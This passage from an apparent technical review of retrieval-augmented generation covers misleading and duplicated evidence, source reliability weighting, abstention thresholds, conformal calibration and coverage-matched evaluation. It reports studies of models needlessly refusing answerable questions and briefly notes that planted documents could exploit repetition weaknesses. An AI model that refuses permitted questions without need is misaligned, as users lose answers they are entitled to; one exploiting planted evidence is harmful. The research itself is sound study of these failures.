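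The memory check cut the rate of answering from misleading evidence from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also discarded half of the correct answers from good passages. The rate fell most for Llama on Natural Questions, from 74.3% to 10.4%. It barely changed for Phi on HotpotQA, from 13.6% to 13.0%, because Phi declined 95% of those questions when it had no passages, so the check seldom had an answer from memory to compare.

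The NLI check gave almost the same protection and lost fewer correct answers. It fails when the model's answer from memory matches the passage's wrong answer, because the passage then supports the model's answer. With this check, Llama still answered 15 of the misleading cases on Natural Questions, all incorrectly.

Most of the lost answers came from the model's poor memory, at least for Llama on Natural Questions. When Setiawan gave the NLI check the correct answer to compare with the passages, the share of correct answers lost fell from 30.5% to 1.1%. A deployed system has no such answer, and people use retrieval largely for questions that the model can't answer from memory. In the degraded condition, 58.3% of correct answers were lost even with the correct answer supplied. The NLI model may have mistaken passages on the same subject for contradictions, though Setiawan didn't inspect them.

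### Independent agreement and copied agreement

Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at first, and each source is right 70% of the time. If three independent sources agree, the chance that they are right is:

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.343 / 0.370 = 93%

If two of the sources copied the third, they would agree with it whatever it said, so the chance is still 70%.

Often a system can't tell whether the sources are independent. Suppose copying and independence are equally likely beforehand. Copies always agree, while three independent sources agree only 37% of the time, so agreement raises the probability of copying from 50% to 73%. The chance that the answer is right is then 76%, much closer to the 70% for copied sources than to the 93% for independent ones.

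For sources that are only partly dependent, a standard formula gives the effective number of sources:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of sources and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent sources and 1 for copies. Five sources with a correlation of 0.8 count as 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2 independent ones.

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula by comparing variances. Each source scores 1 if it is right, which happens with probability p, and 0 if it is wrong. The average of n scores has variance p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r) / n. For m independent sources, the variance is p(1 − p) / m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective number.

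Adding more sources of the same kind barely helps. If the correlation between sources is r, the effective number of independent sources can't exceed 1 / r, so at a correlation of 0.8, a hundred sources count as about 1.25 independent ones. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and derived limits on how precise their combined estimate can be.

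The formula gives the ratio of variances exactly only if the sources' errors all have the same variance, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out. It also describes an average, not the chance that a unanimous answer is right. That chance depends on how the errors come to be correlated. If five sources share one origin 80% of the time and are otherwise independent, their correlation is 0.8, and a unanimous answer is right 71% of the time, compared with 99% for five independent sources. With the shared origin, five agreeing sources are slightly weaker evidence than three (71% against 72%), because agreement among more sources makes a shared origin more likely.

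The models that read the passages also share errors, as Jev and GPT-6 Astra did, so the formula applies to them too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.206 between the errors of ten language models that judged the quality of answers, so even when all ten agreed, they counted as only 3.5 independent judges. Using different model families or prompt styles didn't remove the shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the same formula to a panel from seven model families and finds that its nine judges count as two independent votes.

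### Tracing passages to their origin

Copied support is common in at least one search product. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* examined 256 answers from the Tencent Yuanbao search assistant, all of which an automatic check had accepted as correct. In 33.2% of them, the answer cited several web pages whose support for its main claim came from a single origin. Counting distinct websites does not detect this problem, because nearly every real answer passes that test.

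The data are mainly Chinese and come from one service, so the share could be quite different elsewhere. The study included only answers that had passed the correctness check, so the 33.2% measures how often apparent corroboration provides no real support, not how often it is wrong.

The same researchers trained small models to judge, among other things, whether an answer's support has at least two independent origins. On a benchmark of real search results with some added documents, the models scored between 0.82 and 0.90 macro-F1 on this, which seems good enough to correct many inflated counts of independent sources. Tracing can show that five passages come from one source, but not whether that source is right. It also depends on clues in the text, so a page that rewrites a story without naming its source may still be counted as independent.

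### How models respond to repeated text

Repeating a passage has little effect when nothing contradicts it. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026) asked models about invented events, which the models couldn't answer from memory. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy.

| Documents in the prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One | 72.6% |
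| Five copies of it | 72.1% |
| Five paraphrases of it | 71.6% |
| Five of different kinds (news, blog, encyclopedia, corporate, social media) | 87.8% |

The gain from five different documents ranged from 11 to 24 points across the four models tested. Ross and colleagues credit the variety, but one clear document may explain most of the gain. The five documents always included an encyclopedia article, and Llama reached 84.6% on questions where it was given only such an article.

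In *CUE-R* (2026), inserting a duplicate passage shifted which passages the model relied on, though it changed whether the answer was correct in at most 6.7% of 60 examples.

Repetition matters more when passages conflict. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 open models two contradictory tables about an invented person or thing, each with a named source. Most of the models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Showing the social media table twice reversed the preference for government in all 13. The average shift was 30 percentage points when both copies came from the same user and 34 when they came from two users. When a single table named both users as its sources, the shift was only 6 points. The models therefore responded mainly to the repeated text rather than the number of sources.

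Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, found a similar effect with disputed yes/no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable. Given up to ten documents that opposed its first answer, Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer on 62.9% of questions when the documents were distinct and 69.8% when they were paraphrases of one document. For a Gemini 2.5 model, the figures were 63.7% and 75.6%. With only one or two documents, however, distinct ones changed Llama's answer more often than paraphrases did. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and its prose may be clearer than paragraphs taken from web pages, which could account for part of the difference.

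Anyone able to add documents to a collection could exploit these weaknesses by planting false ones.

Naphade recommends removing duplicates. Comparing texts can find exact copies and close paraphrases, but not two articles that reporters wrote in their own words from the same press release. It can also discard one of two independent records because both say "The bridge opened in 1932". Schuster and colleagues warn that removing duplicates is harder in real systems than in their experiment, and that a system shouldn't do it without considering the source.

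Telling models to ignore simple repetition weakened its effect, but usually not enough to restore their original source preferences. Fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B to respond the same way whether or not a table was repeated, and adding a prompt about credibility, cut the effect by 79% in one comparison. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for government sources over unattributed information. This method limits the extra weight a copied claim gains, but the model can still prefer a source that is wrong.

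### A search that returns one side

Passages can be independent and well sourced and still mislead if they cover only one side of a question. Ranking by relevance doesn't prevent this, because every document in the results can be highly relevant while the set leaves out the other side (*Factual Yet One-Sided*, 2026). One possible cause is that dense retrievers favour the answer their own language model predicts, a bias found by Avigad and colleagues.

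Suppose a large collection has equal numbers of passages giving 1932 and 1937, but each passage returned by the search has a 90% chance of giving 1932. Five returned passages would then all agree 59% of the time, compared with 6% if both dates were equally likely to be returned.

A user's assumptions can also bias the result. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), giving agents a wrong hypothesis before they searched lowered accuracy by up to 43.5 points. The agents may have looked for evidence supporting the hypothesis, but they may also have trusted the user or repeated words from the hypothesis that the search engine then matched. Telling agents to seek evidence against the leading answer, or to open a source for each candidate, didn't reliably solve the problem, because opening more counter-evidence didn't always make the answers more accurate.

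A question's wording affects how models read the evidence as well as what evidence they find. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025), models answered health questions correctly most often when the phrasing leaned towards the truth and least often when it leaned away from it. This held for every arrangement of documents tested.

A system can deliberately search for both sides of a question. To build the set of disputed questions, Naphade turned each question into two opposite statements, such as "Vaccines cause autism" and "Vaccines do not cause autism", and searched Google for both. For 16% of the questions, the searches still found no usable document on one side.

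Searching this way also changes what the verdict counts mean. Naphade's questions averaged 4.5 passages for "yes" and 4.7 for "no". A question with a settled answer could look evenly disputed because the system had requested evidence for each side. The search is useful for finding a missing objection, but the split in its results no longer estimates how divided the sources are.

### Rating the sources

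A system can also give more weight to more reliable sources. The simplest method is to set the weights by hand. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) set them by type of source for 120 health documents. The share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 48% to 72%, but the measure of adversarial documents retrieved fell only from 0.32 to 0.28. Weighting by type of source also can't identify a mistake on a normally reliable site.

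Reliability can also come from a source's record, but Yang and colleagues needed questions with known answers to learn their sources' errors. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, avoid that requirement by comparing the sources with one another:

1. Every source starts with the same weight.
2. The system answers a set of questions from each source separately, merges equivalent answers and takes a weighted vote.
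3. Each source's reliability is the share of its answers that match the winning ones, leaving out the questions it couldn't answer.
4. Sources with higher reliability get more weight, and steps 2 and 3 repeat until the weights settle.

This works well if sources make different mistakes, because a mistake that few sources share seldom wins a vote. It fails when enough sources copy the same mistakes. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and three of five sources copy an origin that is right 60% of the time, while the other two are independent and right 90% of the time. The three copies win every vote, so the method rates them 100% reliable and the two more accurate sources 58%. Hwang and colleagues report that their method beats the alternatives when sources differ in reliability, but their simulations give each source its own chance of being right and don't seem to include copying.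 Merging sources with a common origin before the vote would help, if the system can identify them.

*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that scores the documents in the prompt after each response, then adjusts the usefulness and reliability ratings of their sources. These ratings can improve with experience, but only if the document scores reflect truth and not just influence on the answer. In GRAB-RAG's misleading condition, only the edited passage offered an answer, so a score based on influence would probably have rated it the most useful of the five passages.

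## Deciding whether to answer, report the disagreement or abstain

No signal from the search, the passages or the model is certain, so a system has to decide how much doubt to accept before it answers. The right amount depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do compared with the benefit of a right one.

### The cost threshold

Suppose a right answer gains g points, a wrong one loses w points and abstaining scores zero. If an answer is right with probability p, its average score is:

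p × g − (1 − p) × w

This is at least zero when p × (g + w) is at least w, so the system should answer when:

p ≥ w / (g + w)

With g = 1 and w = 4, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. An answer with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5 on average, so the system should decline. An answer with a 90% chance scores 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits this kind of rule to a 1970 paper by Chow, but chooses the threshold t first and sets the scores to match. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses t / (1 − t) points, which is 4 points when t = 0.8. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) awards 1 − t and deducts t, which is the same rule with both scores multiplied by 1 − t.

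If the system abstains, the user may have to find the answer some other way. If abstaining therefore carries a penalty of a points, the threshold falls to (w − a) / (g + w). With a = 1 in the example, that is 0.6.

The rule also needs an accurate p. If a system rates answers at 0.9 but only 70% of them are right, it will give them all and lose an average of half a point on each.

### Why one threshold is not enough

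The threshold determines whether a system answers or abstains, but the system can also search again, report that its sources disagree or ask the user to clarify the question. The best choice depends on why p is low.

In situation 4 of the bridge example, three passages give 1932 and two give 1937. Suppose the probabilities are 0.60 for 1932, 0.35 for 1937 and 0.05 for some other year. Answering 1932 has an expected score of 0.60 − 0.40 × 4 = −1, so a system with only the threshold would abstain. Suppose also that reporting both years scores half a point if either is right and loses 4 points if neither is. Reporting both then has an expected score of 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 4, or about 0.28, which is better than abstaining.

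In situation 1, where none of the five passages contains the answer, the best choice may be another search. Suppose it has a 16% chance of finding the answer, and that answers found this way are right 95% of the time. Each such answer is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75 points on average, so the search is worth 0.16 × 0.75 = 0.12 points, minus the cost of running it. This assumes the system abstains if the search fails. If it instead gives a wrong answer after more than about 4% of failed searches, searching lowers the expected score.

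A clarifying question helps when the user knows something the system doesn't, such as whether "opened" means opened to trains or to cars, but it can't settle whether 1937 is a misprint.

| Situation | Answering share | Leading share | What to try first | Response if doubt remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: all silent | 0 | Undefined | Search again in a different way | Abstain, and state that the passages found don't give the year |
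| 2: one gives 1932 | 0.2 | 1 | Check that the passage describes this bridge and its opening; look for a second source | Answer 1932 and name the source if p reaches the threshold, otherwise abstain |
| 3: four give 1932 | 0.8 | 1 | Check whether the four share an origin | Answer 1932 if p reaches the threshold |
| 4: three give 1932, two give 1937 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Compare the dates, sources and wording of the passages | Report both years with their sources |
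| 4, with 1932 for trains and 1937 for cars | 1.0 | 0.6 | Ask which opening the user means, if someone is there to reply | Give both dates and label them |

The system should check the answering share first, because the leading share is undefined when no passage gives an answer. A single total for all kinds of uncertainty, like the one EvidentialRAG uses to choose its response, can't reliably distinguish these rows.

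The designer still has to decide how small the leading share must be before the system reports a conflict. One dissenting verdict among four lowers the leading share to 0.75, so a system with a cut-off of 0.7 would not report a conflict, whether the dissent came from a misreading or a real conflict.

### Combining the signals

The simplest way to combine signals is a fixed rule. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a system that blocks an answer if the model declines or a separate support check crosses a threshold. Suppose each of two signals wrongly blocks 10% of good answers and misses 30% of bad ones, and their errors are independent. A rule that blocks an answer when either signal flags it misses 9% of bad answers but blocks 19% of good ones. Requiring both signals to flag an answer lowers the share of good answers blocked to 1% but raises the share of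 bad answers missed to 51%.

A classifier can instead learn how much weight to give each signal. Selective generation does this with confidence and sufficiency, and the conflict-aware score does it with confidence and predicted risk. The classifier still outputs a single number, and its weights suit the mix of questions it was trained on.

A system can also keep two estimates, one for the answer from memory and one for the answer from the passages. SABER, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Abstain?*, introduced, does this without retraining the language model:

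1. It records the model's internal activations after the model reads the question alone.
2. The model writes three chains of reasoning from memory and three from the retrieved text, then judges each one. SABER averages the activations from those judgements separately for memory and for the text.
3. Two small predictors use all of this to estimate the probability that the memory answer is right and the probability that the passage answer is right.
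4. SABER compares each estimate with a threshold, which is 0.5 by default.

| Memory answer | Passage answer | Response |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 | Below 0.5 | The memory answer |
| Below 0.5 | At least 0.5 | The passage answer |
| At least 0.5 | At least 0.5 | Whichever has the higher estimate |
| Below 0.5 | Below 0.5 | "I don't know" |

The predictors were trained on about 69,000 labelled cases per model, from five question sets with conflicts between the model's memory and the text. The main test gives 1 point for a right answer and deducts 1 for a wrong one, so the correct threshold under the cost formula is 0.5. The table compares SABER with Implicit-SCR, the best of the prompts that instruct the model to weigh its sources. Scores are in points per 100 questions, and the last column shows them recalculated for w = 4.

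| Model and method | Coverage | Wrong among answers | Score, w = 1 | Score, w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SABER | 65.0% | 16.2% | 43.9 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Implicit-SCR | 59.8% | 28.8% | 25.4 | −26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SABER | 58.5% | 12.9% | 43.4 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Implicit-SCR | 81.6% | 38.5% | 18.8 | −75 |

SABER also had the best scores on two 3-billion-parameter models. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reliable refusal requires access to a model's internal states. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because SABER's predictors were trained on thousands of labelled examples, while most of the other methods in the abstention test relied only on a prompt. A classifier trained on the same examples but given only the model's text would be a fairer comparison. When the systems had to answer every question, a fine-tuned method beat SABER on Natural Questions with Llama-3.1-8B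 (61.2% against 52.1%), though SABER did better in most other comparisons.

The four outcomes also leave out some distinctions in the decision table. "I don't know" covers both missing evidence and passages that contradict one another. If both estimates are above 0.5 but the answers are 1932 and 1937, at least one estimate must be wrong, since the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1. SABER still gives the higher-rated year, although it could report the conflict instead.

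### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction chooses a cut-off from labelled examples so that a stated success rate holds on average. Nguyen and colleagues used it to keep a set of multiple-choice options. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use it to keep a set of passages that includes at least one that really supports a claim, and a separate set for passages that contradict it. For support, it works like this:

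1. Take a set of claims with labels that show which passages really support each one.
2. Have an NLI model estimate the probability that each passage supports its claim. For each claim, record 1 minus the highest probability among its real supporting passages.
3. Sort the n recorded values. For a success rate of 1 − α, the cut-off is the value at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new claim, keep every passage for which 1 minus the support probability is no higher than the cut-off.

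Suppose there are nine claims and the target is 80%, so the cut-off is the eighth-smallest value. If the values are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.40 and 0.75, the cut-off is 0.40, and the system keeps passages with a support probability of at least 0.60. If the new claim comes from the same source as the nine, its value is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so it has an 8 in 10 chance of being at or below the cut-off.

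That argument holds only if the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Questions drawn at random from one pool meet this condition, but it may fail when the old cases are last year's questions and the new ones are this year's.

The guarantee applies only if the search returned a supporting passage, so it doesn't cover cases where evidence is missing. It also doesn't cover the final verdict, which can be wrong whether the system picks a side or abstains. The system abstains if both sets are empty. If only one set contains passages, it picks that side, and if both do, it picks the side with the stronger passage.

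### How a change in the mix breaks the guarantee

A conformal guarantee holds on average over many kinds of question. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), a standard method reached its target overall on questions about inventions and landmarks, but not within each category.

The same applies to kinds of evidence. Suppose a designer calibrates a system so that 90% of its responses contain no false statement:

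| Passages | Free of false statements | Share in calibration | Share later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| Missing the answer | 70% | 10% | 25% |
| Conflicting | 70% | 10% | 25% |
| Overall | | 90% | 82.5% |

The system performs no worse on any kind of question, but its overall rate has fallen below the promised 90%, and its cut-off does not indicate the drop.

Jenkins and Cardei observed such failures. With a 90% target, the rates on VitaminC, which pairs claims with different revisions of the same Wikipedia paragraph, were 92.1% for support and 92.9% for contradiction. On FEVER, they were 83.3% and 81.5%, even though the calibration claims also came from FEVER. The worst shortfall was 12.7 points, for contradiction with an 80% target. Shuffling the claims raised the support rate to 88.6%, but the contradiction rate was still only 83.6%, so the order of the claims wasn't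 the whole cause. Calibrating on FEVER and testing on VitaminC gave a support rate of only 77.9%.

Jenkins and Cardei reduced the shortfall on FEVER by grouping claims by the first letter of the Wikipedia page and setting a separate cut-off for each group, which raised support from 83.3% to 86.9%. They tried this after seeing the shortfall, and the first letter is a crude guide to difficulty. Grouping questions by answering share and dispersion seems more promising for RAG, since a system can measure both before it answers. A change in the number of questions in each group would then matter less, but a change within a group would still break the guarantee. Each group would also need enough labelled cases.

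In a small live test, the system also failed to abstain when evidence was missing. The researchers turned 60 VitaminC claims into questions, retrieved eight passages for each and had Qwen2.5-7B write answers, which they split into 194 statements. For 142 of these, no passage gave evidence either way, but the system abstained on none of them. The cut-off probably explains this. At 0.918, it admits any passage with a support probability of at least about 0.08. This makes it easy to include real evidence, but some passage will nearly always get in even when there is none.

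Other conformal methods remove doubtful statements from an answer until everything left is true for, say, 80% of questions. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that this guarantee also fails when the questions change or the prompt contains distracting material. They point out that an empty answer counts as fully factual. If the filter empties half of the answers and 60% of the rest are free of errors, it meets an 80% target (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8). With w = 4, the remaining answers would lose points on average.

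### Leaving the decision to the model

Many systems simply tell the model to decline when the evidence is poor. Muhamed and colleagues tested this with RefusalBench, which covers six flaws, each at three strengths. The flaws are ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, and a request for an opinion or prediction that the facts can't settle. At the mildest strength, the question is still answerable and the model should answer it. At the other two, the model must refuse and name the flaw.

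No model reached 50% refusal accuracy with several documents, but some failures were refusals that named the wrong flaw. Detecting a flaw and naming it were separate skills. With a single document, GPT-4o seldom failed to refuse when it should have, but it named the right flaw only 54.1% of the time.

A model needs to identify what is wrong with the evidence because the remedy depends on it. If two passages give different years and the model labels the problem as missing information, the system will search again and may find the same two years. *EARS* (2026) cites another benchmark, ConfuseBench, in which models also struggled to identify the cause of their uncertainty.

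The models' confidence was little help in telling right responses from wrong ones. They gave the maximum confidence to more than 73% of their responses, although only 40% to 69% were right. Models that missed fewer necessary refusals tended to refuse needlessly more often, with a correlation of −0.78 between the two error rates.

Training can improve refusals. In RefusalBench, OLMo models trained on preferred and rejected responses refused more accurately than versions trained only on example answers. At 7 billion parameters, their refusal accuracy was 3.4 times as high. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained to decline unanswerable questions and then explain what is unclear or missing. On these questions, the model matched or beat much larger models that had not been trained this way.

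### When irrelevant passages cause needless refusals

Retrieval can make a model decline questions it could answer without it. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, used a model's repeated answers to find which questions it already knew, then gave it relevant and irrelevant passages. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on Chinese questions. "Needless refusals" is the share of known questions that the model declined. Overall accuracy counts justified refusals as correct.

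| Passages in the prompt | Overall accuracy | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 0% |
| Ten irrelevant | 29.0% | 35.5% |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 86.3% | 0% |

When every passage was irrelevant, the model declined over a third of the questions it could otherwise answer correctly, but one relevant passage was enough to prevent this.

Training a model to decline can increase needless refusals. One method teaches the model to reply "I don't know" to questions it got wrong without passages. When the trained model was given ten irrelevant passages, its rate of needless refusals rose to 67.8%. Including irrelevant passages in the training examples reduced the rate to 27.0%. Training with relevant passages reduced it to zero, but that model never declined any question.

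Zhou and colleagues reduced needless refusals with a two-stage rule. The system first measures the model's uncertainty without passages and how much adding the passages changes that uncertainty. If these measurements suggest that the model or the passages can supply the answer, the system answers. Otherwise, it applies a refusal threshold. In tests with the untrained model and ten irrelevant passages, the rule cut needless refusals from 77.0% to 28.2% and raised overall accuracy from 43.7% to 52.3%, compared with a refusal threshold alone. The researchers tuned the thresholds on separate questions, but the main results cover only cases where every passage is irrelevant.

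These refusals are mistakes only if the designer wants the system to answer from memory when the passages don't help.

### Results from newer models

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, on 700 answerable questions about the game Minecraft and 300 about features added after the document collection ended. The models could use both their memory and the retrieved passages. Thirteen of them were tested both with and without extended reasoning, which made 40 configurations in total.

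On average, models abstained on 17.1% of unanswerable questions without retrieval and 56.4% after one search. When models were allowed up to two more searches, the rate fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, then searched again and answered from a passage about Magma Cubes.

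This weakens the case for another search in situation 1. With w = 4, ten more wrong answers per 100 unanswerable questions lose 40 points, while 0.8 more right answers per 100 answerable questions gain at most about 4. The experiment can't show whether the extra queries or the longer prompt caused the harm. A designer could keep the second search but add a separate sufficiency check after it, so that the model doesn't decide alone whether to answer.

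Newer and larger models weren't reliably better at reporting that information was missing. The correlations with release date (−0.16) and total size (−0.24) weren't statistically significant. Some recent models denied that the new item existed. When asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, Qwen3 32B answered that the armor wasn't a recognized item and so gave no protection. Thakur and colleagues count such denials as failures, because an old collection can't rule out items added later. Under a more lenient rule that accepts denials, one search still helps and further searches still hurt, but the finding about release date changes.

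*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used the strongest models in any of these tests, though without retrieval. Eight models answered 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, with abstention as one option. Each question also had a version in which a wrong option replaced the right one.

When the right option was present, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained on 36.1% to 48.5% of questions, and ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63.0%. Removing the right option raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average. Only the two largest increases, 11.1 points for ChatGPT Astra and 10.8 for Claude Fable 5.1, were statistically significant.

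Wilcox and colleagues call an abstention "false" whenever the right option was present. That label is harsh for obscure findings, since a model that doesn't know the answer has good reason to decline. Astra also had the highest overall score, 54.1%, which counts right answers and justified abstentions. But half the questions had no right option, so a system that always abstained would have scored 50%.

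Moon tested whether stating the penalty for an error in the prompt controls when a model abstains, using 12 versions of small open models without passages. With a stated threshold of 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point, so the models responded to the format and not to the penalty.

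Larger models may respond more strongly to a stated threshold. Moon cites tests by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than they would have by never answering. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), scores on hard questions also fell well below zero as the stated penalty grew.

Applying the threshold outside the model ensures that raising it never makes the system answer more questions, but this approach still needs suitable calibration data. When Moon calibrated P(True) on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, a threshold of 0.75 did worse than the simple format line.

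### Needless refusals against confident errors

A stricter policy that loses x right answers and prevents y wrong ones is worthwhile when the harm it prevents, y × w, is greater than the benefit it loses, x × g. The balance also depends on the share of users' questions that the system can't answer, which benchmarks usually set arbitrarily.

Two models from *DeclineCraft* illustrate this, both with one search and extended reasoning off. The figures for right and wrong answers are approximate because the accuracy score gives half credit for partly correct answers.

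| Outcome | Qwen3.5 27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, right | 77.2% | 56.8% |
| Answerable, wrong | 21.8% | 21.9% |
| Answerable, declined | 1.0% | 21.3% |
| Unanswerable, admitted the gap | 36.0% | 87.7% |
| Unanswerable, did not | 64.0% | 12.3% |

With w = 1, Qwen scores higher than Gemini only if fewer than about 28% of the questions are unanswerable. With w = 4, that threshold falls to about 9%, but both models score below zero whatever the share of unanswerable questions, so the decision to answer should not be left to either model.

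*LIT-RAGBench* (2026) reports similar differences. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly abstained whenever its passages contradicted one another, but it also declined 25.9% of the questions it should have answered, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5.

Fine-tuning a model to abstain may not avoid the trade-off between caution and helpfulness. In *DeclineCraft*, fine-tuning raised the share of gaps that one 3-billion-parameter model reported from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the model then attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. The three fine-tuned models tested were more cautious than the best ordinary models but correspondingly less helpful, so the overall trade-off was about the same.

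### Comparing systems at equal coverage

A system can look more accurate just because it answers fewer questions. Suppose system A answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 54 right, while system B answers 80 and gets 68 right. A looks better on selective accuracy, with 90% compared to B's 85%.

If system A answers 60 questions and gets 54 right, while system B answers more, a fair comparison keeps only B's 60 most confident answers. If 56 of those are right, B's accuracy at equal coverage is 93%, compared with 90% for A, so B is better at choosing which questions to answer. When each right answer adds one point and each wrong answer subtracts w = 4, A scores 54 − 24 = 30, while B scores 20 at its original coverage and 56 − 16 = 40 at A's. B can therefore outscore A by raising its confidence threshold, without improving its confidence signal.

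A method can lower its error rate by answering fewer questions, as the SABER results show. With Qwen2.5-7B, SABER's error rate was 66% lower than Implicit-SCR's, but it answered 58.5% of the questions, compared with 81.6% for Implicit-SCR. When Zhu and colleagues adjusted SABER's threshold to match Implicit-SCR's coverage, its error rate was 19% to 53% lower across the four models. The largest reduction was on Llama-3.1-8B, where the two methods' coverage was already similar before the adjustment.

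A prompt gives only one level of coverage, so the researcher has to adjust the other system to match it. If both systems produce confidence scores, it is better to compare them at several levels of coverage, because one may be more accurate at 20% and the other at 80%. Tied scores can make exact matching impossible, as probably happened with the conflict-aware score. The researcher should choose the thresholds on one set of questions and measure coverage again on another.

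Reports of disagreement complicate the comparison because they are neither ordinary answers nor abstentions. Counting them as answers gives a system that lists both years for the bridge credit for coverage without choosing one, while counting them as abstentions gives it no more credit than a system that gives no answer. It is clearer to report their rate separately and compare systems that give a single definite answer to the same share of questions.
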